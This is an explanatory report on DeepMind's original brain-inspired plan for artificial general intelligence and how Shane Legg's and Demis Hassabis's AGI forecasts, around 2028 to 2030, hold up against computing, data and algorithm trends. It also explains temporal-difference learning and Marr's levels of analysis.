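# DeepMind's brain-inspired plan for AGI and its founders' dates after the turn to language models

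## The founders, their forecasts and the terms needed

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the artificial intelligence laboratory DeepMind in 2010. Its aim from the start was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do, and its founders expected to achieve it around 2028 to 2030. They planned to use algorithms modelled on the brain and programs that learn by acting in games and other simulated worlds. Most of the progress since 2020 came instead from programs that learn to predict text, but the founders who gave those dates still find them plausible.

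### The founders and the company

Hassabis was one of the best chess players in the world for his age at 12, worked for a video-game company at 16 and studied computer science at Cambridge before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. These details come from Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* (2026), a reprint of a profile in the Wall Street Journal's magazine. His doctoral research concerned memory and imagination. His host at a Stanford talk explained that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to remember particular events, also lost the ability to picture a rich imaginary scene (transcript in McDowell, 2026). In 2024 Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

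Legg's background was in the theory of intelligence. His 2008 thesis proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence and a way to measure it. He then worked under the neuroscientist Peter Dayan in London, and he was Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2023 (full transcript in Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*). Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI business, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). The dated forecasts below are Legg's and Hassabis's.

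DeepMind's 2010 business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the plan confused the few British investors he could find, and that the company started with only a couple of million dollars. Google bought DeepMind for about $650 million in 2014 but kept it separate from Google Brain, its American AI research unit, which Jeff Dean had co-founded in 2011. Google merged the two as Google DeepMind in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had caught it off guard, and made Hassabis chief executive. He gave up that post in August 2026 to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He said he made the change because AGI was close, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* (2026).

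### Four terms

*Reinforcement learning* means using the rewards that follow actions to learn which actions to take. DeepMind's early test case was Pong, the Atari game with two bats and a ball. The program received about 20,000 pixels from the screen and no information about where the ball was or how fast it moved. At first it jerked the bat around and lost 21–0. Hassabis remembers it going between two and six months without winning a single point. Once it won one, the method could start making moves that tend to lead to points more likely and moves that tend to lose them less likely. Soon the program was winning whole games.

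An *agent* is a system that observes an environment, acts in it and pursues a goal over many steps. The Pong program is a small agent whose environment is the screen and which can act only by moving the bat. The commercial agents of 2026 do longer jobs. For example, when someone asks an agent to fix a bug in a piece of software, it reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

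A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given the words "The capital of France is", a good language model assigns a high probability to "Paris". During training, the network makes such predictions over an enormous body of writing, and a procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. People also use the term for larger systems built on such a network, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The basic training involves no environment or actions, so it fits awkwardly with a plan that centred on agents.

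*Scaling* means improving a model by training it with more computation, data and parameters. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model ten times larger trained on ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as much computation.

### The forecasts

Legg reviewed his predictions every year on his blog. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), posted on 7 December, he wrote that for the past ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still considered 2025 the most likely year, but his expected value, the average of the possible years weighted by their probability, was 2028 because he gave the 2030s enough weight to raise the average. He put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. Two years later he kept the same forecast and described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided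 curve with a longer tail on the late side, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened.

In a comment on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman objected to the 90% range. He argued that such confidence needed an explanation of why other people with comparable knowledge reached different conclusions, and he named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as someone who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that the very few people he knew who followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing power gave roughly similar dates. He also conceded that there was probably selection bias in whom he had asked, so their agreement is weak evidence.

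Hassabis's forecasts come from interviews and talks. He usually says how many years away AGI is, so most of the calendar years in the table are calculated from when he spoke. *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) reports an early forecast. By 2025 he was speaking of five to ten years, which TIME called rather pessimistic by industry standards, since Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was saying that AGI could come as early as 2026. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, includes a long extract from the January 2026 interview at Davos. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* (2026) covers the spring interview on the podcast 20VC. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) has the most recent sequence of dates.

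| Date of statement | Who | Forecast | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Legg | Most likely 2025; expected value 2028; 90% range 2018–2036 | 2025–2028 | Legg |
| 2010, as Hassabis recalled it in April 2026 | Legg | AGI will take 20 years | 2030 | The Decoder |
| December 2011 | Legg | Unchanged: mode 2025, mean 2028 | 2025–2028 | Patel |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | Could be "just a few years" away | No definite year | Bove |
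| 2023 | Legg | 50% chance by 2028 | 2028 | Patel |
| 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 | TIME |
| December 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Tom's Guide |
| December 2025 | Legg | 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 | 2028 | Legg's own statement |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Marcus |
| April 2026 | Hassabis | "Very good chance" within five years; "pretty much on track" | By 2031 | The Decoder |
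| Late May 2026 | Hassabis | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 | McDowell |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | Mint |

Only Legg kept the same date, 2028, though its meaning changed. In 2009 and 2011 it was the mean of his distribution, and by 2023 it was the year by which he gave AGI a 50% chance. The difference is small, since a log-normal curve that starts at the end of 2011, with his original mean of 2028 and mode of 2025, reaches 50% during 2027. But once 2025 has passed without AGI, the same curve gives only about a 35% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2028. In December 2025 Legg still put that chance at 50%, so he had become somewhat more optimistic than his original curve implied.

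Legg's 50% forecast is hard to prove wrong. He joked to Patel that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been mistaken, and he would have to remind them that he had said 50%. AGI in 2027 and no AGI by 2033 would both be compatible with his forecast, though the wider distribution he gave in 2009 would start to look poor if AGI had not arrived by the late 2030s.

Through 2025 and into January 2026, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, so his window moved later as time passed. By October 2026 he had moved the start of the window three years earlier and the end seven years earlier, to 2028–2029. The January and October windows are at least a year apart, so the two forecasts can't both be right.

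"On track" is a looser claim than it sounds, because twenty years from 2010 is 2030, and the window Hassabis gave in January opened only after that. He also had doubts about the schedule in DeepMind's early days. He told his Stanford audience that while the Pong program was failing to score, he wondered whether the company was ten or even twenty years too early. Legg's forecast is better evidence of what the founders expected at the time, because it appears in a post from 2009, whereas Hassabis recalled the twenty-year figure in 2026.

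At Stanford, Hassabis explained his change of mind by pointing to agents and their use of tools, which had become useful in people's work that year. He said that several things he had thought further off had already arrived, and that society needed to hear this because little time remained to prepare. According to Tom's Guide, he admitted that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the matter seriously. That is some reason to discount his tone, but a weaker reason to discount his date, since someone who sincerely expected AGI in 2028 would also want to warn people.

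The size of the revision depends on which earlier estimate is used. The October profile gives Hassabis's earlier estimate for 2026 as three to five years, which makes the change look modest. That fits what he said in May but not what he said at Davos. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, noticed the conflict between outlets and called the exact trajectory disputed. Marcus preferred the January date and expects no AGI this decade, arguing that Hassabis's own definition requires so much that current systems can't do.

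### Two definitions of AGI

In 2023 Legg defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. To check for it, he proposed that researchers first run the machine through a very broad set of tests and compare its results with human performance. They would then search for something that people can ordinarily do and the machine cannot. If they found nothing after a serious search, Legg would conclude that AGI had probably arrived. He has more recently called a machine that meets this standard "minimal AGI".

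Hassabis requires an AGI to be able to do everything human minds have been shown to do, including the work of the most exceptional people. At Davos he said that it would have to do more than solve a hard equation or prove a conjecture. It would have to be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did, and to do this across all fields. He also wanted it to have the physical intelligence of elite athletes. Kanchwala describes a test Hassabis has proposed, which is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Most people would fail that test, so a machine could be an AGI by Legg's definition and still fall far short of Hassabis's.

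The dates in the table are therefore for different events, and the harder one should come later. In January 2026 they were in that order, with Legg at 2028 and Hassabis at 2031 or later. By October Hassabis had moved to 2028–2029, though his definition still required the full cognitive range of the human brain. For AGI to arrive in 2028 on Legg's definition and by 2029 on Hassabis's, a machine would have to go from ordinary competence to Einstein's within about a year, or reach both at once. Neither is impossible, but the closeness of the two dates supports each forecast less than it first appears to.

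Legg had settled on the original date, 2025, about a decade before his 2009 post. Hassabis said at Stanford that the success with language of transformers, the network design behind today's models, was probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years. If the founders set their date without foreseeing the method that produced most of the recent progress, it must have depended on something else.

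## How the 2028 date was derived from computing power and data

Legg based his date on the growth of computing power, but he explained his reasoning differently in his blog post of December 2009 and in the 2023 interview. In the post he argued that computers would soon be fast enough for AGI and that the remaining task was to find the right algorithms. In the interview he gave equal weight to the growth of data, and said he had been thinking this way since about 2001.

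### The argument of 2009

The graph in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, which Legg had used in a talk at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience in London, shows the speed of the fastest computers over the previous 50 years. It gives speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), roughly the number of additions or multiplications a computer can do each second. The scores come from LINPACK, a test in which a computer solves a very large set of linear equations. Legg extended the line with two supercomputers already under construction and a more speculative point in 2019 for a machine IBM was discussing. That machine would be the first to reach 10¹⁸ FLOPS, a billion billion operations a second.

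Legg predicted that the fastest computer would reach about 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, even if growth slowed a little after 2020. People had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that exponential growth couldn't continue another decade, and both times it had. He was more cautious about a claim by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that the growth was double exponential, meaning that the growth rate was itself rising. He now saw some evidence for this in his data but doubted that it would last much longer.

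Estimating a date for AGI from these speeds also requires knowing how much computing power AGI needs, and the post contains no figure for that. Legg had discussed one in the last chapter of his 2008 thesis. The human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a nerve cell can fire about 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations a second. Legg cited Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec for this estimate and called it crude. He noted that researchers in molecular neuroscience tend to think the true figure is much higher, while some theoretical neuroscientists think it could be lower. The fastest computer in 2008 ran at 10¹⁵ FLOPS, and engineers were designing machines ten times faster. Legg wrote that even if the estimate was 100 times too low, a powerful enough computer was only ten years away.

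A figure 100 times higher is 10¹⁸, the computer speed he later predicted for 2020. So even on the pessimistic assumption, computers would be fast enough about five years before 2025. This fits his 2009 conclusion that speed was unlikely to remain the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. His optimism about the algorithms came partly from neuroscience. He also expected faster computers to help with the search, since researchers could try out more ideas and make do with less efficient algorithms.

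This arithmetic only gives a date after which hardware should stop being the obstacle. To get to 2025, Legg still had to guess how long the algorithms would take. He also first made the forecast about ten years before the post, so what he learnt in 2009 could only have persuaded him to keep the date.

### What Legg added in 2023

When Patel asked how he had made such an accurate estimate so early, Legg said he had formed his beliefs around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He had come to accept its claims that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades.

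Legg reasoned that this would make scalable algorithms, which keep improving as they get more computation and data, more valuable. For example, a translation program that relies on rules written by linguists gains nothing from a million extra books, but a program that learns from examples can gain a lot. More computation and data would give researchers more reason to look for programs that learn, so Legg thought they would very likely start to find good ones. Progress in one area would then encourage progress in the others. A better algorithm makes computers and data more valuable, which attracts investment, and faster computers make data more valuable because they can process more of it.

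In the last step of the argument, Legg reasoned that if researchers found scalable algorithms, they should be able to train models during the 2020s on significantly more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected big things to start happening at that point and eventually lead to AGI. In 2023 he thought the field had just reached this stage, which he called the first unlocking step.

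He did not explain to Patel why the threshold should be one lifetime of data. A natural reason is that people become generally intelligent on that much or less, so it is enough for an algorithm as good as the brain's. A machine with far more data might succeed with a worse algorithm, much as a faster computer can make up for an inefficient program. But nobody knows how much worse the algorithm can be, or how long it takes to get from passing the threshold to building AGI.

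Legg's writing from the time supports only the computing half of this account. In the 2009 post, he discussed Kurzweil's claim about computing power but did not argue from the growth of data. He did not make that argument in the last chapter of his thesis either, where he discussed mathematical theory, brain simulation and artificial evolution as possible ways to build intelligent machines. When he restated his forecast in December 2011, he gave a probability distribution and a milestone to expect along the way, but again did not mention data.

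Legg may well have had the idea in 2001 and not written it down. But he described it to Patel 22 years later, when everyone in the field knew that training on trillions of words had worked, and people often remember their old reasons as better than they were.

The weakest part of Legg's argument is the assumption that incentives will lead to discoveries. For decades, drug companies have had an enormous incentive to cure Alzheimer's disease, but they haven't managed it. Legg's case is somewhat better because faster computers make experiments with algorithms cheaper as well as more rewarding. Even so, this is a reason to expect progress but doesn't point to a particular year.

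### Supercomputers and AI clusters

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by LINPACK score twice a year, so it is a direct check on the speeds Legg predicted. The table also includes one cluster that was built to train AI models and never appeared on the list.

| Date | Computer | FLOPS | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Jaguar | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | LINPACK, 64-bit |
| November 2020 | Fugaku | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | LINPACK, 64-bit |
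| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | LINPACK, 64-bit |
| 2024 | Colossus | About 10²⁰ | Theoretical peak, 16-bit |
| November 2025 | El Capitan | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | LINPACK, 64-bit |

At the end of 2020, the fastest supercomputer, Fugaku in Japan, had reached less than half the 10¹⁸ operations per second that Legg predicted. Frontier, in the United States, passed that speed in 2022. An error of two years is small for a forecast made more than a decade ahead. Speeds had to grow by about 78% a year from 2009 to meet his forecast, and they grew by about 65%.

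His prediction for 2030 looks much worse on this measure. The top LINPACK score grew by only about a third each year between 2020 and 2025, and it would have to almost triple every year for four years to get from El Capitan's score to 10²⁰ by the end of 2029.

The computers that train AI models have grown much faster. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started up Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster reached a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ FLOPS roughly five years before Legg's deadline.

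Much of the gap between Colossus and El Capitan comes from numerical precision. LINPACK requires 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Scientists who simulate the weather or a nuclear explosion need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. A neural network can learn well with 16-bit numbers, which have two or three significant digits. A chip needs much less circuitry and memory to multiply them. An H100 is about 15 times faster on 16-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones.

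The comparison also favours Colossus too much, because its figure is a theoretical peak, while El Capitan's LINPACK score measures sustained speed. Training runs often reach less than half the theoretical peak. But even at 64 bits, Colossus would have had a peak of nearly 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, several times El Capitan's score. AI companies rarely enter their clusters for the TOP500, so the list no longer shows how large the biggest computers are.

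Measured by LINPACK, the benchmark Legg used, the first half of his prediction came true two years late and the second half will probably fail. The argument about AGI depends more on 16-bit speed, which is closer to what training a neural network requires, and by that measure both halves were right. Fugaku had already reached 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2020 on a version of LINPACK that allows lower precision.

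The 2009 post showed signs of this difference. Legg mentioned that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10¹³ operations a second when multiplying matrices of 32-bit numbers. He added that slightly older cards trained deep belief networks, an early kind of neural network, about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. A reader called Aron objected in the comments that the brain runs on 30 watts, so computer hardware must be on the wrong path. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock frequency. At a tenth of the frequency, each core does a tenth of the work for a hundredth of the energy. A hundred such cores do ten times as much work as the original for the same energy, as long as the problem splits into many parts that can run at once. Graphics chips suit neural network training well because it can be split this way.

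### Chips, spending and algorithms

Computers can get faster through better chips or bigger budgets, and Legg's graph did not separate the two. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives separate figures for the past decade. Legg co-wrote the paper, but the growth figures come from outside researchers, including Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI trends.

They estimate that the computation a dollar buys has grown by about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and that investment in computing hardware has grown by about 2.5 times a year for the last decade. Together these give growth of 3.75 times a year, close to the fourfold annual growth they report for the largest training runs. Over ten years at these rates, better chips multiply the available computation by about 58, and higher spending multiplies it by about 9,500. That is about six doublings from chips and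 thirteen from spending, so spending accounts for a little over two-thirds of the doublings.

Chips that improve 1.5-fold a year would take about 23 years to increase computing power as much as rising budgets have in ten. Someone who correctly predicted the price of computation but assumed flat AI budgets would therefore have expected training runs as large as those of 2026 only in the late 2040s. A forecast of AGI in the 2020s that relied on large training runs also depended on the spending boom. Legg included such a boom in his 2023 account, where he said that better algorithms would attract investment. He didn't mention it in his 2009 post, so the part of his reasoning that best explains the growth in AI computing is again one that he described only afterwards.

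Genewein and colleagues also estimate that algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year. For example, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, has fallen at about that rate. They attribute most of the gains to many small changes and only a small part to breakthroughs such as the transformer. Multiplying the yearly gains from chips, spending and algorithms gives an increase of about 11 times a year, which they round down to ten. They call this the growth of effective compute.

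This is the best evidence for Legg's claim that more computation and data lead to better algorithms. Small improvements have kept arriving as investment has risen, much as we would expect from his argument. But the figure measures how much more efficiently machines can do something they could already do, so it can't show how soon researchers will discover how to make them do something new. AGI may depend on several discoveries of that sort. Genewein and colleagues similarly think that the growth of computation is fairly easy to extrapolate, but that it is hard to say how much ability it will produce.

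Spending can't keep growing this fast indefinitely, since five more years at 2.5 times a year would multiply annual spending by almost 100. If budgets stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving at the same rates, effective compute would grow by about 4.5 times a year instead of 11. By Legg's argument, then, AGI is most likely to arrive while budgets are still rising quickly. If it hasn't arrived by the time they level off, the chance of it arriving in each later year is lower. Genewein and colleagues think current trends might continue at least until the end of the decade, but also that the present approach might reach its limits by then.

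### Training data and a lifetime of experience

Legg's claim about data is easiest to check for text. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day for 80 years would read about 3.5 billion words, more than almost anyone does. A person who hears and reads a more ordinary 30,000 words a day takes in fewer than a billion in the same time.

Google trained BERT, a language model it released in 2018, on about 3.3 billion words, or roughly what that extreme reader would read in a lifetime. Developers usually count training text in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, or more than 60 such lifetimes of reading. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or more than 3,000 lifetimes. Language models therefore passed Legg's threshold for text just before the 2020s and far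 exceeded it within a few years.

But crossing this threshold did not by itself produce major advances. In 2007 Google engineers built a language model for translation from about two trillion tokens, more than 400 lifetimes of heavy reading. It was much simpler than later language models and counted how often short sequences of words occurred. It helped make translations more fluent, but it could not hold a conversation or solve a problem. The extra text became much more useful once researchers had the transformer and enough computing power to train large versions of it. This is consistent with what Legg told Patel, since he made the threshold conditional on finding scalable algorithms. The growth of data therefore cannot account for the date on its own, because the text was available more than a decade earlier, when researchers still lacked the algorithm.

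Legg spoke of everything a person experiences, and most of that isn't text. A common estimate is that each eye sends the brain about a megabyte of data a second. Over 80 years, at 16 waking hours a day, two eyes would send more than 3 × 10¹⁵ bytes. Llama 3's training text is about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, at four bytes a token, or around a fiftieth as much. By this measure, the largest text datasets of 2024 still held much less data than a lifetime of experience.

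Comparing bytes probably makes experience look richer than it is. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive. Someone looking at a wall for a minute receives about 120 megabytes and learns very little. An encyclopedia article contains far more useful information per byte because its writers have selected what matters. Legg's threshold is therefore only a rough guide. Depending on what counts as data, models passed it in 2007, passed it around 2018 or had not yet passed it in 2024.

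### What it means to repeat the date

The forecast itself allows a more exact check. The two dates Legg gave for his log-normal distribution, a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, are enough to fix its shape. If T is the number of years from a chosen starting point until AGI, the logarithm of T follows an ordinary bell curve. Call the centre of that bell curve μ and its standard deviation σ. Then:

- mode of T = e^(μ − σ²)
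- mean of T = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Legg first gave the two dates in December 2009. Counting from the start of 2010, the mode (2025) is 15 years away and the mean (2028) is 18, a ratio of 1.2. For a lognormal curve, the mean divided by the mode is e^(3σ²/2), so σ is about 0.35. The median, e^μ, is 16.9 years, so the curve reaches 50% close to the start of 2027. The middle 90% of the curve runs from 2019 to 2040.

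Legg's own 90% range in 2009 was 2018 to 2036. If he divided the remaining 10% equally between earlier and later dates, he gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving after 2036, compared with 9% on the log-normal curve. He was much less certain in a 2011 survey. Assuming no catastrophe interfered, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. A log-normal curve fits these answers well too, but its σ is about 0.7, twice that of the earlier curve, and its mean falls in about 2032. Yet that December he wrote that his forecast was unchanged, so he had evidently settled on the middle of his distribution but not on the length of its tail.

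In both 2023 and December 2025, Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. On the second occasion, in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he said that minimal AGI could take one year or five but would probably take about two.

A curve made in 2009 can't give the same probability at both times. Each year without AGI rules out some of the early dates, and the remaining probability spreads over the later ones. Because the curve has a long right tail, much of that probability falls after 2028. The table shows the result for the end of 2028, the most generous reading of "by 2028". The last column starts the curve in 2012, because Legg first called it log-normal on 31 December 2011.

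| | Counted from 2010 | Counted from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Median | About the start of 2027 | About the start of 2027 |
| 90% range | 2019–2040 | 2020–2039 |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2028, if none by late 2023 | 49% | 51% |
| The same, if none by the start of 2026 | 34% | 36% |
| The same, if none by the end of 2026 | 25% | 27% |

In these figures, 2025 and 2028 mean the start of each year. Using the middle of each year instead changes the percentages for 2026 by less than two points.

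When Legg spoke to Patel in 2023, his 50% was almost exactly what his old forecast implied. He raised his estimate relative to that forecast only when he repeated the 50% in December 2025. If he says 50% again at the end of 2026, that will be about twice the probability his original curve gives.

Legg could reasonably have become more optimistic. To move from 35% to 50%, he needed evidence a little under twice as likely if AGI was coming by 2028 as if it wasn't. Two years of rapid progress in language models could easily be that strong. His 2011 survey answers imply a wider curve, which gives only about a 19% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 if it has not come by the start of 2026. Raising that to 50% would take evidence about four times as likely if AGI was coming by 2028 as if it wasn't. Either way, his December 2025 forecast depends on recent evidence as well as his 2009 beliefs, even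 though the year is the same.

This calculation assumes that Legg always meant the same thing by AGI. His last two forecasts are for minimal AGI, but in 2009 he wrote only of "roughly human level AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI, which would include the most exceptional human achievements, three to six years after minimal AGI. His guess of about two years suggests minimal AGI at the end of 2027, and so full AGI between 2030 and 2033. If by "roughly human level" he meant something closer to full AGI, his date has moved later.

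## The brain-inspired plan of 2009 to 2017

In 2009 Legg expected neuroscience to supply some of the algorithms that AGI still needed and machine learning to supply the rest. Hassabis, who worked at the same London institute, the Gatsby Unit, thought neuroscience could supply more of them.

### Legg's division of the brain

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg described the brain as "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". The brain's reinforcement-learning system learns which situations and actions lead to reward. The cortex interprets sensory input, for example by recognizing a pattern of light as a cup on a table. Legg thought neuroscientists understood the reinforcement-learning system far better than the cortex.

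Legg had asked leading experts whether they would understand reinforcement learning in the human brain within ten years, and they replied that they already had a pretty good idea of how it works. He also discussed the subject in a talk at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October 2009. Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that Legg pointed to genetically modified mice, which let researchers switch parts of the reward system on and off to learn what each part does.

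Legg called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack". Neuroscientists would soon have detailed maps of its wiring, but he didn't think a map would explain much, and they had only limited ways to observe the cortex at work. He expected little help from them for at least five years. Machine learning would have to fill the gap, and he guessed that within ten years it would produce "hierarchical temporal generative models" good enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI.

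A generative model learns to produce new data like the data it has seen. A temporal one does this for data that changes over time, such as video, so it can predict what comes next. A hierarchical one works in layers. Given video of a tennis match, the lower layers of a hierarchical temporal model might predict how edges and colours will move in the next instant, while the upper layers predict who will win the point.

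Legg listed several techniques that might lead there, including deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time, and slow feature analysis, which looks for features that change slowly because objects persist longer than individual pixel values. None of these is now a main way to build large systems. His general description has held up better. Language models fitted it fairly well by 2019, although Legg had been writing about perception and action.

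At Birkbeck he combined his guesses into a scenario for the early 2020s. In it, better learning algorithms and a fairly good understanding of the brain's reward system would lead many groups to work on brain-like AGI, and the groups with promising results would get time on the largest supercomputers. He also expected that nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make such a machine safe. AI companies did get the computers, but used them mainly to train language models, whose design draws little on the brain's reward system.

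Legg expected facts about the brain to provide hints rather than a finished design to copy. In the comments on his post, he argued that the space in which a working design must lie shrinks exponentially as these hints accumulate. If each hint rules out half of the remaining designs, ten hints leave about one in a thousand. But nobody knows how many designs there were at the start or how long it takes to try one, so this reduction doesn't give a date. The hints also lead only towards designs like the brain's, and an easier design might be quite different. In the abstract for a seminar the following March, Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), Legg argued only that the brain's architecture provides "useful design insights".

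He drew on mathematics as well as the brain. At Birkbeck he also described MC-AIXI, a program based on a mathematical theory of ideal intelligence. It had learnt noughts and crosses and a simple version of Pac-Man without any built-in strategy.

### Temporal-difference learning

Legg was interested in the brain's reward system because it appears to use temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that computer scientists already had. Rewards often come long after the events that lead to them. For example, a chess player may lose on move 40 because of a mistake on move 12. Temporal-difference learning adjusts each prediction of reward to agree better with the one made a moment later, so it doesn't have to wait for the final result.

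Let V(s) be the total reward the learner expects from situation s onwards. When it moves from s to the next situation, s′, and receives a reward r on the way, it changes its estimate as follows:

- V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner now expects and what it expected a moment ago. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the learner corrects in each update. A discount γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

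Suppose a monkey sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets juice worth 1. All values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. On the first trial, the step from the light to the tone produces no error, since both have a value of 0. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the tone's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from the light to the tone produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because the tone now has a value of 0.5. The light's value rises to 0.25, although the juice never comes directly after the light.

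| Trial | Error, light to tone | New value of light | Error, tone to juice | New value of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.6875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

Value spreads backwards from the juice to the earliest sign of it. With more trials, both values approach 1 and both errors approach 0.

Temporal-difference learning came out of research on animals. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) connects it with second-order conditioning. A dog learns that a bell means food, and then a light comes on before the bell several times without any food. The dog begins to respond to the light too. A rule that learnt only from food would give the light no value. But in temporal-difference learning, if the bell is worth 1, the first pairing of light and bell produces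 an error of 1 and raises the light's value to 0.5.

Neuroscientists later found a similar signal in the brain. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine cells in the midbrains of monkeys. The cells fired rapidly when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learnt that a cue came before the juice, the cells responded to the cue instead. If no juice followed, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. The prediction error behaves in the same way. When the tone is worth 1, the juice gives an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and missing juice gives 0 − 1 = −1. Peter Dayan, who later supervised Legg, was one of the researchers who made this connection in 1997.

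This is strong evidence that the brain learns from something like a prediction error, but weaker evidence about the exact algorithm. In 2009 Legg noted that different findings favoured three variants of TD learning (actor-critic, Q-learning and Sarsa), and expected the answer to become clear within a year or so. Eight years later, Hassabis and colleagues still wrote only that the brain uses "a form of TD learning".

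The rule also works only if the learner can tell which situation it is in. That is easy with one light and one tone, but in ordinary life no two moments produce exactly the same sights and sounds, so the learner has to recognise today's tone as the same as yesterday's. In Legg's design the cortex did this, so understanding the reward system would not be enough to build an AGI.

### Algorithms without the wiring

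Hassabis presented his version of the plan on 14 August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco. AGI was still a slightly disreputable aim. Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers because they feared other academics would call them cranks. According to a profile on the website of SPE, an engineering society, Hassabis stalled on stage before he said the term.

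He explained his reasoning two days before the talk in an interview, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He wanted to know what algorithms the brain uses, not how nerve cells and chemicals carry them out. According to a blogger's summary of the talk in HTM Watch (2010), he presented this as a middle way. He argued that traditional AI had ignored the brain, the only known example of high-level intelligence, while projects such as Blue Brain, which aimed to simulate brain tissue in detail, would reveal how the brain is wired but not what it does.

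Hassabis told The Kurzweil Library that AGI by detailed simulation was at least 50 years away, which means 2060 or later. The founders' dates of around 2028 to 2030 therefore depended on a shortcut that would save about 30 years.

Hassabis and colleagues later justified the shortcut with a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr thought that to understand a complex biological system, researchers need to know its goal, the procedure that achieves the goal and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. He called these the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels. For an adding machine, the goal is to find a sum, the procedure might be to add each column of digits and carry the tens, and the parts might be gears or transistors. An engineer who knows the procedure can build an adding machine from any suitable parts, while one who has only a wiring diagram may never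 work out what the machine does. Hassabis wanted to use the brain's goals and procedures but expected to implement them differently in silicon.

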